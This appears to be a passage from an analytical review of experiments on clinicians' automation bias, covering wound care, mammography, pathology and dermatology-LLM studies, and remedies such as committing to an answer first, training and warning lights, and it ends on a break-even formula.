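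| Physicians compared with nurses | 9.1 points lower | Not significant |
| Favourable view of the AI | 2.5 points higher per point of perceived benefit | Not significant (stated trust) |
| Age | Not significant | Not significant |

The 2025 and 2026 studies agree about skill, training and gender. This is weaker confirmation than two independent studies would give, because the same group ran both, apparently with the same task, and the samples may overlap. The results for work experience are less consistent. It had a ratio of 1.89 in the 2026 study but did not predict accuracy among the 481 clinicians who worked alone in the 2025 study.

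A more basic problem with the 2024 measure is that it counts agreement with the advice rather than switches to it, so it includes photographs that participants would have got wrong anyway. The 2024 paper does not report the participants' average score without advice. If they were wrong as often as the 481 clinicians, on about 21% of photographs, the advice would account for about 18 of the 39 percentage points.

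People who are bad at spotting maceration would agree with wrong advice more often than skilled people even if nobody looked at the advice, which complicates the search for predictors. Participants without certified training agreed with wrong advice 45.8% of the time, compared with 29.1% for those who had it, a gap of nearly 17 points. But in the 2025 study, clinicians with a relevant qualification were about 12 points more accurate with no advice at all (85.0% against 73.2%). Most of the 17 points could therefore reflect greater skill at judging wounds rather than greater resistance to wrong advice. The regression adjusted for unaided performance, but a score on six photographs is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably left some of the difference in place.

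In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the software generated suggestions for a comparison group of physicians without displaying them. When a hidden suggestion was incorrect, the physician's first diagnosis still matched it in 40.4% of consultations. The figure was 56.9% when physicians saw the incorrect suggestion, and the 16.5-point difference was not statistically significant.

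Measuring only how often clinicians agree with wrong advice also misses the benefits of correct advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, researchers recorded each clinician's diagnosis before and after AI support, across 1,300 assessments. Clinicians corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so deference to the AI does not readily explain the change.

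### Nurses compared with physicians

Kücking and colleagues concluded in 2024 that physicians were less susceptible to automation bias than nurses, but the raw rates of agreement with wrong recommendations were almost identical, at 39.4% for nurses and 37.5% for physicians. The 9.1-point difference appears only after adjusting for training, unaided performance and the other characteristics. One possible explanation is that more of the nurses had certified wound training, which would have offset a greater tendency to follow the software. The adjusted figure compares a nurse and a physician with equal training and skill. The raw figures are more useful to a hospital that wants to know which of its current staff will follow a wrong recommendation.

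The 2026 analysis found no significant effect of profession. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the analysis measured how often decisions were correct, whether the advice was right or wrong. Suppose nurses were right 96% of the time with right advice and 60% with wrong advice, while physicians were right 90% and 66% of the time. With an even mix of right and wrong advice, both groups would average 78%, and profession would seem not to matter, although the advice swayed nurses considerably more. To detect this, the researchers would need to test whether the effect of wrong advice differs between the professions (an interaction). A non-significant average difference can't establish that nurses and physicians are equally susceptible, let alone that nurses are more so.

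Similarly, someone who trusts the AI should gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong, and these effects can cancel out in a model of overall accuracy. The 2026 finding of no effect of trust is therefore compatible with the 2024 finding that people who saw more benefit in the system agreed with more of its mistakes. Self-reported trust may also be a poor predictor of behavior. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

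The pilot study contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. The difference could be due entirely to specialism and task, rather than to whether the participants were nurses or physicians. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, while the nurses were judging short written cases from primary care.

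The German group has not quite settled on an answer either. Its poster *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, by Busch, Kücking and Hübner, cites both analyses but still lists "physician role" among the traits that make people more resistant to wrong advice. The evidence that training increases resistance is better, although part of that effect may be ordinary skill at reading the photographs. The qualified group in the 2025 study included certified wound nurses as well as dermatologists, so job title alone would have been a poor guide to who had that skill. Many nurses have specialist training in wound care, and the comparison between nurses and physicians could differ for a task such as reading ECGs, where physicians have more of the relevant training.

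## Radiologists and pathologists shown a wrong AI reading

Three experiments found very different effects of wrong AI advice on doctors who read images. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Pathologists estimating tumour cells switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 7% of readings. Pathologists diagnosing lung tissue did so in only 0.2% of readings, although they agreed with more than three quarters of the wrong predictions. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted and how often they showed wrong advice, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of how suggestible the doctors were.

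### Mammograms with an invented AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide the patient's next step. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

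The 11 inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The 11 with moderate experience rated 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and the five most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Those five averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

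As in the wound study, the gap between the two figures combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. RSNA and Sánchez both describe it as a fall in accuracy from the first figure to the second, which is a little misleading because the figures concern different mammograms and every reading came with a suggestion.

In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases both with AI prompts and unaided, which is the right baseline. On cancers that the software failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the software. The study was small, however, and it measured omission errors, whereas following a wrong BI-RADS category is a commission error.

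Experience seems to have made Dratsch's radiologists more resistant to bad advice, not just more skilled, according to a separate measure of bias. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on it, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. (An error in this direction is more likely to bring a healthy woman back for tests than to miss a cancer.)

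### Estimating tumour cells twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first without AI help. Nearly all the participants were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI prediction on the screen. The researchers used a working model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

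Laboratories need to know the percentage of tumour cells in a sample because a genetic test can miss a mutation if there are too few. For direct DNA sequencing, a common method, the threshold is 25%. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They recorded automation bias when a participant's first estimate was correct but the AI's prediction and the participant's second estimate were both wrong. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%.

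By the same test, participants followed the AI from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times, compared with 38 times from right to wrong. So on the question of whether a sample could be sequenced, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the difference could be due to chance. Yet the estimates themselves improved, with the average error falling from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when there was no time pressure. Both can happen because an AI can bring most estimates closer to the truth while moving a few to the wrong side of the cutoff for sequencing.

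The 25% threshold also hides most of the AI's influence. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 50%. She has moved halfway to the AI's figure, but she was above 25% all along, so nothing counts as a switch. If she had started at 20% and the AI had put the figure at 40%, the same ten-point move would have taken her across. Anchoring is the movement itself, and researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

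weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's prediction − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI and 1 means she adopted its figure. In both examples the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the prediction, and it can produce values below 0 or above 1. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used an adjusted version, which averaged 0.51, and also fitted a regression to all 560 pairs of estimates. Leaving out its constant and the allowance for differences between participants, the result was:

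second estimate ≈ 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's prediction

Giving the AI nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually better than relying on one. The paper also cites research suggesting that people give advice too little weight, moving only about 30% of the way towards it. However, participants were still swayed by poor predictions, though less than by good ones. The prediction's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

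These weights may overstate the AI's influence. A pathologist who makes a bad first estimate will probably do better on a second look two weeks later, with or without help. If the AI is accurate, her second estimate will also be closer to its prediction, so the change will look like AI influence in the regression. Some of the 38 harmful switches could likewise have come from the second look alone, such as an estimate that moved from 27% to 23%. The size of the overstatement can't be determined without a control group.

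To study time pressure, the researchers put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But in those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The weight on the AI's prediction also rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, which may explain the larger errors, since relying more on a prediction that is far off moves the final estimate further from the truth.

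The increase in reliance was statistically significant on a separate test. The increase in severity is less certain because it rests on only 19 cases on each side. The errors varied so widely that the 8.4-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest change in frequency. A countdown on each image is also an unusual form of time pressure, since pathologists normally rush when specimens pile up.

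### Ninety-three agreements and twelve harmful switches

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that was seldom wrong, unlike the AI in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model's prediction, four weeks apart, and half of them did the aided reading first. Their tasks included deciding whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from elsewhere. Their accuracy was 83.2% alone and 91.7% with the model. With the model, 9.1% of answers changed from wrong to right and 0.6% changed from right to wrong.

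The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided readings. The pathologists' diagnoses in those 120 were as follows:

| Diagnosis without AI | Right with AI | Matched the wrong prediction | Wrong in another way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 12 | 0 | 34 |
| Wrong | 4 | 81 | 1 | 86 |
| Total | 26 | 93 | 1 | 120 |

Guo and colleagues write that pathologists "adopted" the wrong label in 93 of these 120 readings (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, however, the same pathologist also got the case wrong without the model. Only 12 were harmful switches, so counting agreements overstates them nearly eightfold. The pathologists were right without the model in just 34 of the 120 readings, and they switched to the wrong label in 12 of those. That 35% rate is the better measure of how easily the model misled them, and it is still uncomfortably high.

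The figure of 12 out of 34 is also imprecise. All eight pathologists saw the same predictions for the same 15 cases, so their 120 readings are not independent. Even if they were, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in five to one in two.

Some of the 12 switches may have been unrelated to the model. In another 20 readings, pathologists who were right without AI were wrong with it even though its prediction was right, so their diagnoses evidently varied between sessions. Some pathologists did the aided reading first and the unaided one four weeks later, so a switch in their case is a difference between two readings rather than a change of mind.

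The model may also have contributed to some of the 81 shared errors, since a prediction that matches a pathologist's diagnosis can discourage them from reconsidering it. Pathologists corrected only 4 of their 86 wrong diagnoses when the model was also wrong, though nobody knows how many they would have corrected without it.

### Why the three results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that affects the size of the result:

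| | Mammograms | Tumour cells | Lung diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 30% of suggestions, after ten right ones | Substantial errors on about half of the images | 2.3% of predictions |
| Source of the errors | Invented by the researchers | The model's own mistakes | The model's own mistakes |
| Unaided judgement | None | Two weeks earlier | Four weeks earlier or later |
| Main measure | Accuracy with right and with wrong advice | Harmful switches as a share of all aided estimates | Agreement and harmful switches when the model was wrong |

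When researchers report harmful switches as a share of all readings, as Rosbach and colleagues did, they are multiplying three quantities together:

harmful switches = share of advice that is wrong × share of those cases the clinician gets right alone × share of those in which she switches

For the lung diagnoses, the rate of harmful switches is 2.3% × 28% × 35%, or 0.2%. If 30% of the predictions had been wrong, as in the later mammograms, equally suggestible pathologists would have made harmful switches in 3.0% of readings. The model's real mistakes fell on hard cases, where the pathologists were right alone only 28% of the time. If the researchers had also assigned the wrong predictions to cases at random, the same pathologists would have been right alone about 83% of the time, and harmful switches would have reached 8.8%. That is nearly forty times the actual rate and higher than the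 7% for the tumour-cell estimates.

The frequency of errors probably also changes how people behave. The pathologists saw a wrong prediction in about one of every 44 cases, which gave them little reason to check the rest. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions far more often, but only after ten right ones had given them grounds for trust. Frequent errors might make readers more careful, while an early run of right answers might make them less careful. Researchers could test this by showing the same wrong suggestions early to some readers and late to others, or by varying how many there are. None of the three groups did this, so the lung pathologists' 35% may not hold for a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

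Difficult cases lower readers' unaided accuracy, and readers also follow advice more readily when they have no quick way to check it. Pathologists judge tumour cells by eye because counting them takes too long for routine work, so they have no firmer figure to compare with the AI's. The lung trial doesn't show how pathologists respond to wrong advice on easy cases, because the model made no mistakes on the easiest third, where pathologists working alone were right 99.2% of the time. The nursing students at Ohio State did see misleading predictions about patients they would otherwise have found easy, and many followed them.

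Radiologists who can be swayed by wrong AI advice can still do well with a tool that is seldom wrong. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The rate of cancers found between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. It might have been higher with AI if radiologists had been less careful whenever the software raised no concern. The 2023 mammography experiment shows that radiologists will follow bad advice, but it was not designed to estimate how often they do so in a screening clinic.

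### Committing to an answer first

An obvious remedy is for clinicians to record their own answers before the software displays its suggestion. Disagreements are then harder to overlook, and the hospital has a record of their unaided judgement that it can use to count helpful and harmful changes of answer. Neither pathology study tested this. Participants gave their unaided and aided answers in separate sessions weeks apart, and in the aided session they could see the prediction while they worked.

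In a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI suggestions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the suggestion first, they followed the wrong ones in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own reading first, they changed a right answer to match a wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

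A difference of four readings is no evidence that it helps radiologists to commit to their own reading before seeing the AI's. The experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, but the comparison may, if anything, make committing first look better than it is. When radiologists read first, the researchers counted only changes from right to wrong. When the AI's suggestion came first, they appear to have counted every reading that agreed with it, including some mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

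Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI did much better in the same experiment, cutting the two rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. But according to AuntMinnieEurope, the heatmaps came last of the three conditions, so the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. The radiologists in Dratsch's study also had a heatmap on their screens, and most still followed the wrong suggestions.

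Committing first could also make clinicians too reluctant to change their minds. Physicians can anchor to their own first diagnosis, as Berner's did, and someone who has written an answer down may defend it against good advice as well as bad. Good advice was far more common in the lung trial, where pathologists made 473 helpful switches to a right prediction and 12 harmful switches to a wrong one. If committing first had prevented half of the harmful switches, six more diagnoses would have been right, but preventing seven of the helpful switches would have more than offset that gain. Stubbornness was already a bigger problem than harmful switching, since in 324 readings the pathologists were wrong alone and stayed wrong even though the model was right.

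The balance would be different for the tumour-cell estimates, where following the AI across the 25% threshold did harm more often than it helped. A rule that made pathologists equally resistant to all advice would have slightly improved their yes-or-no answers but made their estimates less accurate overall. Whether a hospital should want staff to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's therefore depends on how good the software is compared with the people using it.

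The other drawback of requiring a diagnosis first is the added time. In the lung trial, the median reading took 95 seconds without AI and 76 seconds with it. A pathologist who has to reach her own diagnosis first will need roughly the full 95 seconds, plus time to look at the prediction and reconsider. Over 100 cases, losing the 19-second saving adds about half an hour, and ten seconds of reconsideration per case would add another 17 minutes. These figures are rough, since medians don't add up exactly and neither pathology study timed anyone who committed to a diagnosis first. For a quick visual estimate, typing in a number beforehand would take very little time. Busy readers may also treat the first answer as a formality because they know the software's answer is coming.

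A hospital could reduce the extra time by asking pathologists for a first answer only when the software is likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues divided their cases into three groups by the model's confidence, which the pathologists never saw. All the wrong predictions fell in the least confident group, which held 37% of the cases. Asking for a first answer only on those cases would have covered all the model's errors with a little over a third of the extra time. However, the researchers drew the groups after the trial and had only 15 errors to place in them. With another hospital's scanners and patients, the same model might make some mistakes with high confidence, and this rule would miss them.

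## Physicians answering with a language model's advice

The software in the mammography and pathology experiments showed a category, a percentage or a diagnosis. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can also give its reasons in fluent prose and cite the sources it used. A physician can check these against what she knows, which ought to help her catch wrong advice, but they could also make wrong advice more convincing.

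Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested advice that came with citations. They built a dermatology assistant called CORA, which searches a collection of clinical guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches again if it hasn't. It then passes the best passages to a language model, which answers from them and lists the ones it used.

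The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. All but three had finished their specialist training, 20 of them at least ten years earlier. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly from collections of medical exam questions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, the physician kept the original choice or changed it. The researchers never told participants whether CORA's answers were right, and the invitation did not mention that some would be wrong.

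Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Of all 736 responses, 14.9% changed from wrong to right and 3.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of 11.8 percentage points.

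No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of these changes could have come from a second look alone. Few of the corrections seem to have come about that way. All 110 were on questions that CORA got right, and in another 44 responses, where the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, no physician switched to the right answer. This isn't proof, because those questions were probably harder and wrong advice may have discouraged physicians from rethinking their answers.

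### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

Chanda and colleagues used two measures of reliance, each of which covers only the responses where following the advice would change the outcome:

- adoption = share of responses switched to CORA's answer, when the physician was wrong alone and CORA was right
- resistance = share of responses left unchanged, when the physician was right alone and CORA was wrong

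Physicians adopted right advice in 110 of 171 responses (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Ideally both figures would be 100%. The published counts are enough to work out the whole breakdown:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 473, of which 6 switched to a wrong answer | 48, of which 17 switched to a wrong answer |
| Wrong alone | 171, of which 110 switched to the right answer | 44, of which none switched to the right answer |

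Physicians gave up their own answer 64% of the time when CORA was right and they were wrong, and 35% of the time when CORA was wrong and they were right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Chanda and colleagues conclude that this was not automation bias, which they would expect to push resistance close to zero. That is a very high standard, because automation bias is a tendency, and dermatologists who abandoned a right answer in 17 of 48 cases showed some of it. The lung pathologists switched to the model's wrong label at the same rate, in 12 of 34 readings, but both samples are so small that the match could be a coincidence.

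In the six remaining harmful changes, the physician and CORA had both chosen the right answer, and the physician then switched to a wrong one. These may have been slips, and they can't be blamed on wrong advice.

Physicians also kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, so they missed more questions by keeping their own answers than by deferring to CORA. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have scored 87.5%, almost five points more than they did. A clinic shouldn't adopt that as a rule, though, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which were just 45% of the full set. CORA may be much less accurate on the others.

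### When a citation seems to support the answer

Physicians' reliance varied greatly with how they had rated the cited passages:

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases where a passage seemed to support CORA, and in 2 of 25 where none did.

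Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. For instance, a guideline might say that a drug treats rosacea when the question is which drug to try first. A physician who sees the drug's name highlighted could easily take that as confirmation.

Relying on the citations was still reasonable on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions for which most raters found a supportive passage and on 65.8% of the rest. When only the physician or only CORA was right, it was CORA in 84% of responses with perceived support and 67% of those without. The 92% resistance in the table is therefore less impressive than it looks, because physicians rejected most unsupported advice, whether it was right or wrong. They avoided 23 wrong answers by doing so but passed up 33 right ones.

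The researchers relied on physicians' own ratings of citation support rather than randomising it. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer and before settling on their own. Those who had begun to doubt their first answers may have rated the passages more generously than those who were sure of theirs. The ratings would then predict the final answers without having caused them. Hard questions could also produce both unsure physicians and plausible-looking passages. The researchers told participants to rate the passages separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every rating, but that does not rule the problem out.

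The study identifies the circumstances in which physicians deferred to wrong advice, but every participant also saw citations, so it can't show whether the citations made them defer. The abstract's claim that "citations created an important asymmetry" therefore goes further than the design allows. The main evidence for a causal effect comes from an experiment by Ding and colleagues, which Chanda and colleagues cite. Participants reported more trust in a language model's answers when these came with citations, even randomly selected ones. But they were not experts, and they reported trust rather than making decisions.

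To settle the matter, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing both right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. More wrong answers would also help, since the resistance figures come from 48 responses. The answer key adds a little uncertainty, because if an exam question's official answer is out of date, a physician who followed a current guideline instead would count as misled.

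Ordinary use might be riskier than the experiment. Participants had to assess every passage before going on, whereas a busy physician may only notice that the answer has citations. Participants also didn't see the names of the guidelines and textbook, and a respected name could make a passage more persuasive even when it gives no evidence for the answer.

### Explanations

Researchers had already tried explanations as a safeguard with older kinds of software. In a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues that used written patient cases, recommendations from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI CONSILIUM*. The explanations may still have helped somewhat, but the result is consistent with the Ohio State study, in which annotations gave almost no protection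 against misleading predictions.

A language model's written explanation is easier to follow than a highlighted image, and its effect seems to depend on the reader. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI. Among laypeople, language-model explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right (about 13%) and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong (about 21%). The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers treat it as part of the evidence.

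The physicians were less resistant when they saw the AI's answer and explanation before forming their own view. The physicians in Chanda's study always answered first, yet they still gave up a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. The two studies differ too much to show why. Perhaps a dermatologist can test a rationale against her own knowledge more easily than she can dispute a passage from a guideline.

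Explanations can also raise performance overall. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a HealthManagement.org article, reports on an experiment in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice, with its errors left in, in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five. But the overall score doesn't show whether step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4's mistakes more persuasive. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

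### Physicians trained to question the model

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt because it requires no change to the software. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians. All the physicians had already completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

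Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The 22 in the control group received the recommendations unmodified. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

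| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the treatment group's cases had none planted. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points becomes about 23 points on the flawed ones. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did so. If the others were unaffected, the gap on the flawed cases was about 33 points among those who consulted it.

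The trial had no group without advice, so, as in the wound study, part of the gap may be help that the treatment group missed rather than harm from the flawed advice. The flawed advice lowered these physicians' average by less than two points if they would have scored 75% without ChatGPT, but by nearly twelve if they would have scored 85%. Qazi and colleagues nevertheless attribute the whole gap to automation bias.

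Twenty hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output, did not stop physicians from being misled. But all 44 had taken the course, so nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have lost the same 14 points or more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 physicians, all of whom were also trained. Researchers could answer the question by randomising which physicians take the course before everyone receives the same flawed advice.

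### Sixty patients who contradicted the AI

Clinicians might also learn to distrust a bad tool by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with a fictitious drug for a fictitious disease. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

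The labels did not reflect any real difference, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. Physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "lowly sensitive" ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other.

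It was reasonable to follow the labels at first, since physicians had nothing else to go on. The more worrying result is that they still believed them after 60 patients. Their own choices helped to hide the error. At the average treatment rates, a physician would have seen roughly this:

| AI's label | Treated, of whom recovered | Untreated, of whom recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 27, of whom 19 | 3, of whom 1 | 19 of 30 |
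| Lowly sensitive | 17, of whom 12 | 13, of whom 3 | 14 of 30 |

(The numbers are rounded, so the recoveries do not always add up.) More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered only because more of them got the drug. A physician who noticed only the total recoveries would have thought the labels were right.

A physician also saw only three untreated patients in the highly sensitive group, so she could hardly learn that some patients recover without the drug. If she credited the drug with every recovery among those she treated, she would rate it at about 70, which is almost exactly the average rating. In the other group she had 13 untreated patients for comparison, and the average rating was nearly correct. The averages could match for other reasons, but physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients, and so saw fewer of them go untreated, rated the drug as more effective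 for that group, which fits this explanation.

In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone. Physicians again tended to trust the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical experience gave no obvious protection. But the physicians had little chance to use their experience, because they knew nothing about each patient except the label. In practice, a physician could notice that a "lowly sensitive" patient was otherwise just like those who had responded.

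Feedback in practice is usually slower and less complete, which would make learning harder. A hospital could help by compiling outcomes by label and treatment, as in the table above, where the equal recovery rates are easy to see. The experiments tested only whether physicians would notice the equal rates themselves, seeing one patient at a time.

### A warning attached to each case

The studies of citations, training and outcome feedback had no comparison group without the remedy, so they show that many errors remained but not how many the remedy prevented. Researchers have compared explanations with other ways of presenting advice, with mixed results. Explanations improved average performance in radiology and increased agreement in Umerenkov's study, but they did not offset the effect of a biased model in Jabbour's.

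A more specific warning has done better in a randomised trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes an experiment much like Qazi's, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six vignettes and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Both groups could see the same recommendations, but one group was also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light. The researchers derived the score and light by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

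A red light identifies which recommendation the physician should check, unlike general advice to be careful. The ratings also came from other models, whereas an explanation or citation comes from the same system as the answer and may repeat its mistake. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

The benefit also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may detect an error planted in ChatGPT's answer more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all the models made the same error, the light would be green for a wrong recommendation, and the physician would have one more reason to follow it.

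## How a tool that is accurate on paper can do net harm

Showing a nurse advice from a tool that is right more often than she is may not improve her decisions, although people often argue that it must. The wound classifier was right more often than the clinicians, though Kücking and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. When the same group showed clinicians AI advice about wounds, the overall effect was equivocal.

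Whether a tool helps a nurse depends on when she follows it as well as on how accurate it is. If she copied every answer, her accuracy would equal the tool's, and if she ignored every answer, it would stay as it was. If she follows only some answers, her accuracy need not fall between those two levels. She can end up less accurate than she was alone if she follows the tool more readily when it is wrong than when it is right. Even if she makes more right decisions overall, the errors she adds may be worse than the ones she avoids.

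### Counting the switches

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient is urgent, the net effect depends on six quantities. The values here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | How often the tool is right | 0.90 |
| u₁ | The nurse's unaided accuracy on cases where the tool is right | 0.85 |
| u₀ | Her unaided accuracy on cases where the tool is wrong | 0.80 |
| g | How often she switches when she is wrong and the tool is right | 0.5 |
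| h | How often she switches when she is right and the tool is wrong | 0.6 |
| w | How many helpful switches it takes to make up for one harmful switch | 1 or 3 |

For a helpful switch to happen, the tool must be right, the nurse must be wrong alone, and she must change her mind. The share of all cases in which this happens is a(1 − u₁)g. Harmful switches work the same way with right and wrong exchanged, so:

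net effect = a(1 − u₁)g − w(1 − a)u₀h

Suppose the nurse sees 10,000 patients. The tool is right about 9,000 of them. Alone, she would misjudge 1,350 of those, and the display leads her to correct 675 of these errors. The tool is wrong about the other 1,000 patients. Alone, she would judge 800 of those correctly, but the display leads her to get 480 of them wrong. With the tool, she makes 8,645 right decisions instead of 8,450, so her accuracy rises from 84.5% to 86.45%.

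If harmful and helpful switches matter equally (w = 1), the tool does net good. If a harmful switch is three times as bad as a helpful one is good (w = 3), the 480 harmful switches count as 1,440 against 675 helpful ones, and the tool does net harm. The break-even weight is only about 1.4.

Setting the net effect to zero gives the break-even accuracy, the lowest accuracy at which displaying the advice does no net harm:

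break-even a = wu₀h ÷ (wu₀h + (1 − u₁)g)

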